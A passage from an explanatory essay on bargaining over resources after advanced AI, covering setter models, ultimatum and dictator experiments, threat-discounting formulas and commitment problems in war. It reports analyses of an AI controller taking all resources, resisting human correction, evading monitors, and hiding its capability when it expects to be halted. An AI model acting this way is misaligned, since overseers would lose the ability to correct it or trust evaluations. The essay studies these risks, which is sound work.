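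Far-sighted groups reach the same outcome. In the first round, they can work out that a refusal would leave C with two more rounds, enough to reach 98 and leave 2 for Group 1. Groups 2 and 3 would then get nothing, so C needs to offer them only a tiny amount to win their votes for the path to 100. Group 3 votes to give up its 20 units because it expects to lose them anyway.

This works only if no single group can block a proposal. When a proposal needs q approvals out of n, the setter can take everything within n / (n − q) rounds, rounded up. Three rounds are enough for any requirement up to two thirds, while a requirement of 90 approvals out of 100 takes ten. Under unanimity, extra rounds don't help C, which still gets the 73 units it could get with a single offer.

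For every default except the setter's favourite outcome, there must also be an alternative that both the setter and enough voters prefer. Ali and colleagues call such problems manipulable. Dividing resources is manipulable because C can always take from one group and give a little to the others. A vote on a single budget usually isn't. For instance, in the earlier example, where the pivotal voter's ideal was 40 and the reversion point was 0, the setter reached 80 with one proposal and could not go higher with a second. The setter could change this by attaching side payments to the budget, because adding transfers makes any such problem manipulable.

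Finally, the talks must have a known end. If they can go on indefinitely, the setter does no better than with a single offer, and sometimes worse. Groups 1 and 2 would hesitate to drop Group 3, because C could later win Group 3's vote by offering it almost nothing and then drop one of them. With a deadline, they know that C will have to stop, so a setter may benefit from inventing one. Under a two-thirds rule, the parties need only three rounds' notice of the deadline. Ali and colleagues leave open how well voters could resist by forming blocs. A group deciding how to vote on a division of space would do well to seek a veto first, and a bloc if it cannot get one.

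### Not knowing what the other side would accept

Suppose that C does not know whether G would have 5 units without a deal or 15. C would have 75 in either case, and can make one final offer. If it offers 15, G accepts and C keeps 85. If it offers 5, a weak G accepts and C keeps 95, but a strong G refuses and C is left with 75. If p is the chance that G is strong, the low offer gives C an average of

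95 × (1 − p) + 75 × p = 95 − 20p,

which is more than 85 when p is below one half. At a p of 0.3, C makes the low offer and averages 89. Three times in ten the deal fails, wasting 10 units that a better-informed C would have saved. At a p of 0.6, C offers 15, so a weak G gets three times as much as it would have accepted. A strong G gets 15 in both cases and gains nothing from C's ignorance.

If C can try again after a refusal, a weak G has a reason to refuse too. In 2016, President Obama vetoed a bill and told Congress that he would sign it if it came back with his concerns addressed. Congress could not be sure whether he preferred the first version to no bill at all. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) open *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* with this example and ask how much a proposer can still extract from someone who refuses strategically.

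One answer comes from a conjecture that the economist Ronald Coase made in 1972 about a monopolist who sells a durable good. Customers who expect price cuts will wait for them, so the monopolist competes with its own future prices and ends up charging close to the lowest price from the start. By the same reasoning, a C that could go on making offers quickly and without end would have to offer G almost 15 units straight away. (This assumes that G keeps its fallback during the talks. If a strong G had to walk out to collect its 15, it would do so at once, since C would never offer it more, and C would have no reason to raise its offer to those who stayed.)

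Ali, Kartik and Kleiner find that a setter can escape this when the other side does not always want more. Suppose the setter wants a budget of 100, the reversion point is 0, and the voter's ideal is either 40 or 70. A voter whose ideal is 40 will accept at most 80, while one whose ideal is 70 would accept 100 if the only alternative were 0. But if the setter asks for 100 and then comes down to 80, the second voter will wait for the 80.

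The setter can do better by starting low. It offers slightly less than 40, and the voter who wants 40 accepts. The voter who wants 70 refuses, because 100 is slightly closer to her ideal. After a refusal, the setter knows the voter wants 70, so it can propose 100 from then on. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner call this leapfrogging. In this example, it beats settling for 80 if the voter is more than two-thirds likely to want 70. They also find equilibria in which the setter compromises quickly and loses most of its advantage, so the outcome depends heavily on which behaviour the parties expect.

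Leapfrogging cannot work when parties who always want more are dividing galaxies. A strong G with nothing better to wait for would be even more tempted by any share that tempts a weak one, and nobody turns down a generous first offer to get a worse one later. Hidden information should therefore protect a weak group better when the parties are dividing space than when they are voting on a budget. This protection disappears if C can make one offer and refuse to make another.

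School budgets again provide some evidence. New York holds about 750 budget votes a year. If voters reject the first proposal, the district may offer a revised one. If that also fails, spending cannot rise above the previous year's level. Evdokimov's *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining* (2022) reports that from 2015 to 2019, voters rejected between 0.7% and 2.4% of first proposals each year, and between about 17% and 33% of revised ones. First proposals failed far more often in the Oregon sample. Uncertainty about voters can explain why some proposals fail, but New York's low rejection rates for first proposals suggest that setters can often judge quite accurately what will pass.

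In Evdokimov's own model, requiring more approvals can lead to a larger budget. If the first proposal failed, the second would have to satisfy a more reluctant voter and so would be smaller. To avoid that, the keenest supporters may accept a first proposal well above their own ideal. The model therefore predicts that states requiring 60% approval may have larger school budgets than states requiring a simple majority, other things being equal.

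It is less clear how well models of this kind explain presidential vetoes. With full information, the basic setter model predicts no vetoes, because Congress would never send a bill the president would reject. Two veto models failed a set of tests based on how often Congress overrides vetoes. Cameron (2012), in *Vetoes, Bargaining, and Boundary Conditions*, replied that the tests were flawed.

### Turning down a bad offer

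So far, G has refused only when it expected to do better by refusing. People also turn down offers they know are the best they will get. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze reported this in *An Experimental Analysis of Ultimatum Bargaining* (1982). They paired 42 economics students in Cologne, and one student in each pair proposed how to divide a sum of 4 to 10 German marks. If the other refused, both got nothing.

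A purely self-interested responder would accept any positive amount, so proposers should have kept nearly everything. The most common offer was half, and the average was about 37%. When the students played again a week later, the average offer fell to about 32%, and responders rejected more than a fifth of offers. People seem to behave similarly when they take turns making offers. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* had players with unequal discount factors bargain repeatedly. A model of short-sighted players predicted rather well whether an opening proposal would be higher or lower than the previous period's final agreement. To explain the size of the difference, the paper added a bias towards refusing inequitable offers.

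Responders who refuse a few marks give up little. To see what happens when they have more to lose, Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the experiment in poor villages in north-east India for *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011). The sums to be divided ranged from 20 rupees, less than two hours' wages, to 20,000 rupees, about 1,600 hours' wages. The instructions encouraged proposers to make low offers, so that there would be plenty to study. Responders were less likely to refuse a given percentage when the sum was larger, and at the highest stakes only one of 24 refused.

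This is discouraging for a group that hopes its reputation for resenting unfairness will get it a fair share of space. Few people would turn down even one unit, or 100 million galaxies, to punish C for keeping the other 99. If anger at an unfair offer fades when the amount is large, G needs some other reason to refuse, and C has to know about it before making the offer.

### Accepting only some of the time

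A responder could adopt a rule of refusing anything less than a fair share. If the proposer knows this, it does best to offer a fair share. But the parties may honestly disagree about what is fair, and then the rule makes both of them lose everything over a small difference.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and AI risk, has proposed a more flexible rule. The responder accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. Suppose that 50 is a fair share of 100, and the proposer wants to keep 80. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer gets 80p on average. This is less than 50 if

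p < 50/80 = 62.5%.

So the responder accepts just under 62.5% of the time.

| Proposer wants to keep | Responder accepts just under | Responder gets on average |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 91% | 41 |
| 60 | 83% | 33 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 90 | 56% | 5.6 |
| 99 | 51% | 0.5 |

Under the strict rule, the last column would be zero in every row. Under the flexible rule, a proposer who believes that 55 is fair still gets a deal nine times out of ten, while one who asks for 99 loses nearly half of its chances of a deal for no gain.

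When the parties have fallbacks, the rule has to use their gains over those fallbacks rather than their totals. In the original example, C would have 75 without a deal and 85 with an equal split of the surplus. If C asks for 95, it is asking for a gain of 20 instead of 10, so G should accept just under half the time. If G used the totals, it would accept 85/95 of the time, or about 89%, and C would average about 93 by asking for 95, more than the 85 it would get from an equal split.

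The rule also works only if a refusal is final. Suppose that a proposer asks for 90 and, if the responder refuses, then offers an even split. The proposer gets 90 about 56% of the time and 50 otherwise, for an average of 72. A responder who expects a second offer should therefore refuse the first and use the lottery only for the offer it believes is the last. It is hard to judge which offer is the last, because an improved offer may be a trick or may reflect something the proposer has learned since.

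The responder must also have a fixed idea of fairness and know roughly what the deal is worth to the other side. If it lowers its standard whenever talks fail, the proposer can push the standard down by being stubborn. The responder also needs a way to show that it will follow the lottery, because once the offer has arrived, accepting 20 is better than getting nothing.

Such a rule gives no protection against harm that the other side would do for its own benefit. Tenants who ignore a warning to pay the rent or leave will lose their homes, because the landlord wants a tenant who pays. If C would take 4 of G's 5 units after bargaining broke down simply because it wanted them, G's refusal to be intimidated would not change what C did. G would have to bargain from a fallback of 1 unit.

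### Solutions that discount threats

Instead of deciding how to respond to each offer, the parties could agree on a formula for dividing the gains. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai proposed the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, in which

C gets T/2 + D/2 and G gets T/2 − D/2,

where T is the largest total that the two can reach together and D is the largest lead over G that C can guarantee itself. This avoids the need to specify a disagreement point, but it doesn't remove the influence of threats. When payoffs are linear and transferable, it gives the same result as Nash's 1953 theory. In the earlier example where both sides threatened each other, D was 62, so the CoCo value gives the same 81 and 19.

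Suppose that C controls a region worth 10 to C or 40 to G, and that G can do nothing except pay C for it. T is 40. D, the largest lead that C can guarantee itself, is 10, which C gets by keeping the region. C therefore hands the region over for a payment of 25, which leaves G with 15. Now suppose that C discovers a way to do 90 units of harm to G without losing anything itself, while still keeping the region. D rises to 100, and C gets 70.

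One alternative is to split the surplus equally but count only fallbacks that each side would choose if the talks failed, given what the other was doing. C would then keep the region for itself, since it would gain nothing by hurting G. But some situations have several such fallbacks, with no obvious way to choose between them.

The ROSE value, a later proposal, goes further. In a simple case like this one, where only C can act, it gives C the most C could have got by pursuing its own interests, and gives G the rest. When both can act, it averages over the orders in which they might take the initiative.

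| | CoCo value: C, G | Equal split from a credible fallback: C, G | ROSE value: C, G |
|---|---|---|---|
| C can keep the region or hand it over | 25, 15 | 25, 15 | 10, 30 |
| C can also harm G at no cost to itself | 70, −30 | 25, 15 | 10, 30 |

The ROSE value compensates C for what it gives up, but not for the harm it refrains from doing. If C found an option that gave it 12 units and ruined G, its share would rise only to 12. The value is still vulnerable to some conditional threats, because a threat to behave worse unless the other side makes a concession can be hard to distinguish from an offer to behave better if it does.

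A formula that ignores threats can also treat sellers harshly. A baker gives up nothing by handing over a loaf that would otherwise go to waste, so the customer owes almost nothing for it. To avoid this, the baker has to settle the price before buying the flour. Similarly, a group that depends on its ability to withhold labour would get only enough to offset the burden of the work. Sabotage that didn't benefit the group in itself would earn it nothing. The formula protects G from extortion but also removes G's own leverage, and G came out 4 units ahead in the earlier contest when both sides threatened.

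### When the threatener commits too

C doesn't have to follow these rules. G's policy of refusing works if C takes it into account before deciding what to offer. But C could adopt its own policy of demanding 95 units whatever G's policy is, and hope that G takes that into account. Each side wants the other to adapt. If neither does, G refuses about half the time, and each refusal wastes 20 units.

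Supporters of refusal reply that G should ignore any commitment that C made only to influence G, and treat the demand as it would any other unfair offer. C would then have no reason to make the commitment. But C could reason the same way about G's commitment to refuse, which G made only to influence C. The argument for refusing therefore cannot by itself determine who should give way.

Differences in their circumstances might settle it. If C faces a hundred groups that have agreed to refuse together, it would have to carry out a hundred threats to make its policy believable, and would lose something each time. A single group facing C alone lacks this advantage. It might also struggle to stay committed, because a human population has to keep refusing after seeing how many galaxies it is turning down.

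## What a controller gives without being forced

If a group can do no damage, has nothing to supply and cannot convince anyone that it will refuse an offer, it gets whatever the controller chooses to give it. That might still be a lot, because space is so large that a controller could make everyone on Earth extremely rich by giving up a tiny share of it.

### The price of a galaxy

If a controller of 10 billion galaxies left the Milky Way to somebody else, it would give up one ten-billionth of its resources, the equivalent of $10 from a $100 billion fortune. The Milky Way has about a dozen stars for every person now alive, so a group with satiable values could get nearly everything it wanted from that one galaxy. Forethought concludes that a tiny fraction of all resources could achieve a near-best future by the standards of many moral views, and that people should try to make sure those views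 get that fraction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has used a similar comparison to argue that a controller barely missing what it gives up is little evidence that it would give. Billionaires don't send strangers $10 just because they would never miss it. A controller also needs some wish to give, though how strong that wish must be depends on its other values.

Suppose that C holds all 100 units and considers giving 10 of them to G. If both have satiable values, with a payoff of 1 − e^(−20x) from holding a share x of the total, the gift lowers C's payoff by about 13 billionths and raises G's from 0 to 0.86. C will make the gift if it cares about G's payoff even a sixty-millionth as much as its own. If C has linear values instead, with a payoff of 1 for holding everything, the gift lowers its payoff by 0.1, and it has to care about G's payoff roughly 12% as much as its own. A C that doesn't care about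 G's payoff at all keeps the 10 units in both cases.

### Moral trade

A group that has something to offer can do better by trading than by waiting for gifts. In Forethought's everyday example of moral trade, one person starts recycling because another has agreed to stop littering, and both think the world is better for the exchange.

The earlier Milky Way case works the same way on a larger scale. Suppose the majority cares only about the Milky Way, and that without a deal, it and the utilitarians would each hold half of every galaxy. If the majority swaps its half of the other galaxies for the utilitarians' half of the Milky Way, both sides roughly double their payoffs, because the majority gets everything it wants and the utilitarians get all but a ten-billionth of what they want.

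The shares can be unequal. If the majority held only 1% of every galaxy, it could offer almost 100 million galaxies' worth of resources for the other 99% of the Milky Way. Forethought compares this to a collector who owns a small part of the world's wealth but buys most of the Roman coins bearing Julius Caesar's portrait, because hardly anyone else wants them as much. Similarly, a few people who cared about the welfare of digital minds could give everyone else resources in exchange for treating those minds better, provided that this required little sacrifice. Groups could also trade risks. If nobody could know whether aliens had already settled a distant galaxy, a cautious group might sell its claim to a bolder one.

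Two groups with linear values usually have much less to trade, because they want the same galaxies for rival purposes. They can gain only from a use that serves both. Let h be the value that each side gets from a shared galaxy, as a fraction of what it would get from that galaxy under its own best use. If each side contributes one galaxy, each gives up 1 and gets back 2h, so sharing pays only if

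h > 1/2.

Suppose a galaxy's inhabitants could be 90% as blissful and 90% as wise as possible. If a group that values only bliss and a group that values only wisdom each contributed one galaxy and used both this way, each group would get 1.8 galaxies' worth of value, compared with 1 if it used its own galaxy alone. If a shared galaxy gave each side only 40% of what it wanted, each would get 0.8 and do better apart. Forethought expects most pairs of linear views to do better apart, because the best use of matter on one view is likely to be a peculiar arrangement that does little for any other.

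A group with no galaxies cannot make even the good trades, because it has nothing to offer. Forethought counts the concentration of power as an obstacle to moral trade. When a few people hold everything, most moral views have no supporter with anything to trade. Majority rule can also obstruct moral trade if the majority bans something that it mildly dislikes but a minority values enormously.

### How much care is enough

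Mohseni calculates how much an AI would have to care about humans once it no longer needed them and they could no longer hurt it. The AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own output and the human payoff:

(1 − a) × κ(1 − x) + a × u(x).

As before, x is the human share and κ is the AI's capability, while a is the AI's degree of care, which Mohseni calls alignment. When a is 0, the AI cares only about its own goal, and when a is 1, only about humans.

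Leaving humans a share x costs the AI κx in output, weighted by 1 − a, and gains it u(x), weighted by a. Let x_h be the share that makes humans as well off as they were before advanced AI, and b their payoff at that point. The AI prefers leaving them this share to leaving them nothing only if a × b is greater than (1 − a) × κx_h, which means that

a > κx_h / (κx_h + b).

Giving humans more than x_h does not relax the condition, because each additional unit benefits them less than the one before. The bound therefore holds under any bargaining rule. The next table uses x_h = 0.1 and b = 0.63, as in the earlier example where humans needed a tenth of all resources.

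| Capability κ | Care must exceed, under any bargaining rule | Care must exceed, if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

At a capability of 10, the AI has to put about 1.6 times as much weight on a unit of human payoff as on a unit of its own output, and at 1,000 it has to put 158 times as much. The last column is higher because an AI with all the bargaining power stops giving as soon as it values keeping the next unit more than giving it away. It may provide the first few units, which do humans the most good, and stop before humans have a tenth.

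Capability cancelled out of the condition for leverage, but it matters here because the AI compares its output with human welfare. The more it can do with a unit of resources, the more it gives up by leaving that unit to people.

Mohseni points out that the exact figures mean little because they depend on the units. Measuring the AI's output in units a thousand times larger would change a capability of 1,000 to 1 and lower the bound from 0.99 to 0.14. But in any units, the bound approaches 1 if capability keeps growing and x_h stays the same.

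The term κx_h is the output the AI could have got from the resources humans need. Acquiring more galaxies doesn't by itself change this term. If the AI's territory grows a thousandfold, its total output grows a thousandfold too, but the share of the territory that people need falls to a thousandth of what it was. The required care rises when the AI learns to do more with each tonne of matter while people still need the same number of tonnes.

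A controller might refuse to give away even a negligible fraction of everything. Suppose a total utilitarian controls all the galaxies. This controller cares about every human being, but might refuse to give a galaxy to 8 billion people if it could use that galaxy to create trillions of lives that were just as happy. To get the Milky Way, those 8 billion would need a controller who cared about them more than about the people who could replace them.

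### Growth and bounded goals

The claim that nearly perfect care is necessary rests on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. The premise is that, as capability grows, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI rises without limit compared with its value to people who have just enough to be as well off as before. A familiar argument supports part of this: more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. The premise also assumes that the value of those resources keeps rising with capability, which is a further step.

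Economic growth could make the premise false. If technology raised what people could do with each unit of resources as fast as it raised the AI's capability, x_h would fall as κ rose, and κx_h would stay constant. If x_h is 1/κ, the bound is 0.61 at every level of capability. Mohseni doubts that the resources people need can shrink indefinitely, because people require land, food and energy, and technology reduces the amounts only up to a point.

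The AI's goal might also be bounded. Mohseni repeated the test with a goal whose value did not grow with capability, using 16,384 combinations of parameters. Humans could still do well without any care from the AI in 37% of them, but the other results changed a good deal.

| Care that humans need to end up better off than before AI | Goal's value grows with capability | Goal's value doesn't grow |
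|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% |
| Some, but less than 0.9 | 21% | 63% |
| 0.9 or more | 42% | 0% |

In the combinations where humans were especially weak, the median care required fell from 0.98 to 0.51. Bounded goals therefore remove the need for near-perfect care, but an AI with no care still left humans worse off in most of the combinations. The earlier example of a satiable C suggests a more hopeful result because C valued additional resources less as it gained more. Mohseni's second test only stops the value of the goal from rising with capability, so the AI still loses the same fraction of its goal with every unit it gives away.

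People may also want to be able to correct the AI, which doesn't get cheaper with growth. Suppose that no amount of consumption would make up for losing this ability entirely. Let c be the weight they put on control and ρ the probability that they would use full control to change what the AI was doing. If the AI had all the bargaining power and had fully achieved a bounded goal, people would be better off than before only if

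a ≥ ρ / (ρ + c).

When c is 0.5, the AI needs a care level of at least 0.17 to accept oversight if people would correct it one time in ten, and at least 0.64 if they would correct it nine times in ten. Better oversight requires more care because the AI has more to lose by accepting it.

Training may also teach an AI to care about a measure of human welfare instead of welfare itself. If only a tenth of that measure depended on how people fared, an AI with a care of 0.9 for the measure would bargain like one with a care of 0.47 for people.

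Finally, a controller's care for humans has to last. Suppose there are many AI systems, caring ones leave 10% of their resources to humans, and systems multiply in proportion to what they keep. Uncaring systems will then spread unless they expect to lose at least 10% in penalties. If monitors catch 30% of them and confiscate a quarter of the resources of those caught, the expected loss is only 7.5%, so uncaring systems still spread. Catching half would raise the expected loss to 12.5%, which is enough. This matters less if a single controller never changes its values and never lets rivals grow, but people then depend on one set of values.

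### People who could keep everything

Arguably, wealth alone would make a human controller generous enough. Suppose a woman values each extra dollar she spends on herself less and less, and has a weak but constant wish to help others. She spends her first $1 million on herself and gives away the rest. With $1 million she gives nothing, with $10 million she gives 90%, and with $100 billion she gives 99.999%. On this argument, a controller of galaxies who is even slightly altruistic would use nearly all of them to benefit others.

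Forethought finds this somewhat persuasive but points out that rich people do not behave this way now. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. If that earns 5% a year after inflation, they could give away $800 billion annually without touching their capital, but they give about $50 billion, or 6% of that. The figure may understate their generosity, since some plan to leave their fortunes to charity when they die. But there is little sign that people give away a larger proportion as they get richer, and some self-interested desires, such as outdoing a rival, may never be satisfied. Even a controller who spent nearly everything on a moral cause might not choose one that helped G.

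Superintelligent advisers might persuade a controller to care more, but Forethought doubts that most people would let them. Politicians tend to pick advisers who already share their outlook, and they ask how to achieve their aims but seldom whether those aims are mistaken. A controller could do the same with an AI.

Economists study giving of this kind with the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. A purely selfish dictator would therefore keep everything. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of 129 papers and found that dictators gave away about 28% on average. Around 36% of them gave nothing, 17% split the money equally, and 5% gave it all away.

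Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed Engel's data and confirmed most of the findings. The one important exception was that dictators give significantly less when they can also take money from the other person. A controller of advanced AI would have that option, so in the original example G keeps its 5 units only if C doesn't take them.

Two experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer come closer to the bargain between C and G, because one person had a much better fallback than the other. In *The Coase Theorem* (1982), they had pairs of people bargain face to face over $14. One person in each pair, chosen at random, was the "controller", who would get $12 if the two could not agree, while the other would get nothing. The surplus was therefore $2. All 12 pairs split the $14 equally, so every controller got $5 less than they would have by refusing to deal.

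In *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness*, Hoffman and Spitzer (1985) changed how people became controllers. The two players first competed at Nim, a simple strategy game, and the experimenters told both that the winner had earned the position. Only 4 of 22 pairs then split the money equally, and controllers took $12.52 on average.

| | Controller | Other person |
|---|---|---|
| Theory: controller makes the final offer | $14.00 | $0.00 |
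| Theory: Nash solution, equal power | $13.00 | $1.00 |
| 1982: position assigned by chance | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| 1985: position earned, average | $12.52 | $1.48 |

The controller's fallback was the same in both experiments, so bargaining theory predicts no difference between them. Once people believed they had earned the position, the average outcome came close to Nash's solution. This weakens the hope for a generous controller, because the founder of a successful AI company, or the leader of a state that won a race to build the strongest systems, would probably feel entitled to the prize. Someone who gained control by luck might be easier to deal with.

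The wording of the instructions may explain part of the change. People who read that they have earned the right to the money may infer that the experimenter expects them to keep it. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) raised this worry in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* about their own experiments, in which people earned the stronger position by doing well in a quiz on current events. Earning the position made dictators less generous in those experiments too.

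They then ran a dictator game in which not even the experimenter could find out what each dictator gave. Most dictators received an envelope with ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper. They opened it in private and removed ten items in any combination, and a student monitor carried the envelope to a stranger in another room. A few envelopes had contained only blank paper from the start, so a stranger who found no money couldn't tell whether a dictator had kept it. Of 36 dictators, two thirds left nothing, 84% left nothing or a single dollar, and only two left half.

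Hoffman and colleagues conclude that generosity in these games mainly reflects concern about what other people will think or do, and has little to do with a private taste for fairness. This slightly overstates the case, since a third of the dictators left something even when nobody could ever know. But the experiment does show how much giving depends on an audience. The students chose in private, whereas everyone would see how a controller of advanced AI divided the galaxies. Whether this made the controller generous would depend on whether it still wanted the good opinion of people who could neither help nor harm it.

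For a group with satiable values, the average gift matters less than the chance of getting nothing, because even 1% of the reachable galaxies would be far more than it could use. In the experiments, between about a third and two thirds of dictators gave nothing, depending on the conditions. These figures can't be used as odds for the real bargain, because the dictators were mostly students dividing about $10, and few of them had spent years seeking power. They also made only one decision, whereas a controller would have to keep leaving G alone for as long as it could take everything back.

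The other person in the experiment was also an equal, and could easily have been the one holding the money. People treat those they don't regard as equals very differently. They kill about 200 million chickens a day, many of them raised in miserable conditions, though most of the people who eat them could afford to pay for better treatment. The comparison is imperfect, because farmers profit from keeping animals cheaply, and a controller with no use for people would have no such reason to mistreat them, though it might want the land.

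If the controller is an AI system, experiments on people offer very little guidance. An AI trained on human writing could have picked up some human habits of sharing, but also the belief that winners deserve what they win. Even a real concern for people might be too weak. Under Mohseni's formula, an AI with a capability of 1,000 and a care of 0.9, which is far more than most dictators seem to feel for a stranger, would still leave people worse off than before it existed.

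## Agreements made before anyone knows who will be in control

In the 100-unit example, everyone knows that C is the controller. A few years earlier, two rivals might each have thought they had an even chance of becoming the controller. Without a deal, each would have faced a gamble between nearly everything and almost nothing, and a party that dislikes such gambles will give up a lot to avoid one. Once the outcome is known, the winner no longer faces a gamble and has little reason to share.

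### The value of an even chance

Forethought works through a case with two great powers, A and B, that each control 10 units of resources today. If they make no deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, and the other will fall back to 1 unit. Both have logarithmic values, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount to their payoff. On this scale 1 unit is worth 0, 10 units are worth 1, and 10,000 units are worth 4. At even odds the gamble is worth

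½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2,

which is the payoff from a guaranteed 100 units. An equal deal would give each side 5,000 units, with a payoff of about 3.7. Either side would accept any guaranteed share above 1%, so they have 9,800 units to bargain over.

If A's chance of winning is p, A needs at least 10^(4p) units to prefer a deal, and B needs at least 10^(4(1 − p)). The last column of the table shows B's share in the Nash solution with equal bargaining power.

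| A's chance of winning | A needs at least | B needs at least | Left to bargain over | B's Nash share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 50% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 11.5% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 6.2% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 1.5% |

A will accept an equal split only if 10^(4p) is no more than 5,000, which means its chance of winning must be below about 92%. B will accept one only if A's chance is above about 8%. Outside that range, the favourite would rather gamble on winning than settle for half. Some other deal would still suit both sides, but it has to give the favourite a larger share as its chance of winning rises. In the Nash solution, B's share stays close to its chance of winning, and B gets that share for certain.

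*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about the United States and China, arguing that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of controlling everything. With Forethought's numbers, the 20% chance is worth about 6 units and the guaranteed 20% is worth 2,000. The favourite gains too, since its 80% chance of control is worth about 1,585 units and a guaranteed 80% is worth 8,000.

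Waiting for more information makes a deal less valuable on average. Suppose A's chance is 80%, which leaves a surplus of about 8,400 units to bargain over, and next year's news will move that chance to either 95% or 65% with equal probability. The surplus would then be about 3,700 or 9,600 units, an average of about 6,600. Forethought proves that waiting shrinks the expected surplus whatever the starting odds. The favourite may still want to hold out, because its position in a later negotiation could be stronger. But the other side can offer it a larger share to settle now, using some of the surplus that a delay would have lost.

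### Linear values

The gain depends entirely on the assumption that extra resources matter less to a party that already has many. If A and B have linear values, an even chance of 10,000 units or 1 is worth 5,000.5 units to each, so neither gains from a guaranteed 5,000. Likewise, a party with linear values is indifferent between a guaranteed 20% and a 20% chance of everything. It would need another reason to make a deal, such as avoiding a destructive race. If racing wasted a fifth of all resources, the even chance would be worth only about 4,000 units, and an equal split would again be better for both.

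The gain disappears only if both parties have linear values. If A's values are linear and B's are logarithmic, then at even odds A needs just over 5,000 units and B needs 100, which leaves almost 4,900 to bargain over. In effect, A sells B insurance. An altruistic group with linear values could get well over half of the resources from such a deal.

Two linear parties can also make a deal based on uncertainty about how valuable resources will be. In one of Forethought's examples, Ava and Ben each expect to hold 50 units of resources whatever happens. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case each unit could do 100 times as much good. Ben values units equally either way. He agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it is not.

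| | Ava's expected payoff | Ben's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 545 | 50 |
| Deal | 1,039.6 | 50.4 |

Ava can't do much better than double her expected payoff, because Ben has only 50 units to sell. In a large market she could multiply it by almost ten. That would be the limit even if the theory made resources a million times more valuable, because the most she can do is stake everything on a possibility with a 10% chance. Ava and Ben would also need someone they both trusted to judge whether the theory was correct, perhaps an AI system they had agreed on in advance.

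### Why the winner might not pay

If A wins and honours the equal deal, it hands over 5,000 units that it could keep. States usually keep agreements partly because they fear sanctions or a bad reputation, but those penalties do little to deter a state that controls nearly everything. B can foresee that A might break the deal, and may prefer to act while it still has some power.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) showed that this problem can cause a war even when both sides know each other's strength and neither wants to fight. Suppose war would destroy 20 of 100 units and leave the other 80 to the winner. B currently has a 60% chance of winning, so fighting is worth 48 units to B and 32 to A. Both would prefer a peaceful split of 50 units each. But A is building a system that will soon make it stronger, and the two will then bargain again.

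| A's later chance of winning | B gets if A then makes the final offer | B gets if B then makes the final offer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 65% | 28 | 48 |
| 90% | 8 | 28 |

If A will make the final offer, B does better to fight now in all three rows. If B will make it, B loses nothing by waiting as long as A's chance rises by no more than 25 percentage points, but does worse by waiting if it rises to 90%. A could promise to leave B 50 units permanently, but would have no reason to keep the promise later.

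Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining breaks down in this way whenever the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than the surplus from peace. In the last row, A's prospects in a war improve by 40 units, while peace saves only 20. If A's chance rose by 5 points at a time, each step would improve its prospects by 4 units, and A could compensate B along the way. A sudden jump in AI capabilities is therefore more dangerous than a gradual rise to the same level.

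B can have reason to worry even if it does not expect an attack. Fearon writes that a declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. In 1914 German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint. Fearon doubts that this problem alone caused the First World War, but thinks it made Berlin more willing to risk war. Even a small concession can be dangerous if it strengthens the other side. In 1939 Finland refused to give up tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more.

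Humans facing an increasingly capable AI might have the less violent option of halting its development. Suppose that stopping now would leave humans and the AI with 10 units each. Continuing would increase the total to 100, but the AI would then be strong enough to give humans only 5. Humans would stop, although both sides would be far better off if humans got 30 and the AI got 70. Mohseni proves in Proposition 5 that humans halt whenever the later agreement would give them less than the present one, and that an AI able to commit to a later split would prevent the wasteful halts. An AI that cared enough about humans would also prevent them.

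Humans would have to know when to stop. In another of Mohseni's results, a highly capable AI that expects to be halted hides its capability if doing so takes little effort and is hard enough to detect. An AI that cares about people may also hide its capability if it values continuing. Evaluations would then fail to warn people when they most needed a warning.

Researchers disagree about how likely states are to start a war over this. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone developed superintelligence, and finds a strong case for its rivals to attack first. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are less sure that such an advantage is possible, because the country would have to be able to survive any retaliation, including a nuclear attack.

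Doubt of this kind makes reassurance easier. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that A would get it first, and a 50% chance that A would then use it to destroy B as a state. The overall risk is 15%. If B would go to war only over a risk above 10%, A needs to persuade B that the last probability is no more than a third, which is easier than proving that A is harmless.

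Public promises might not achieve even that. Patell and Guest point out that the penalty for breaking one would have to exceed the enormous gains from dominating everyone else. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. Leaders also change, and those who stay may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. B could believe that A's government is sincere today and still expect it to break the deal in ten years.

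### Enforcing the deal

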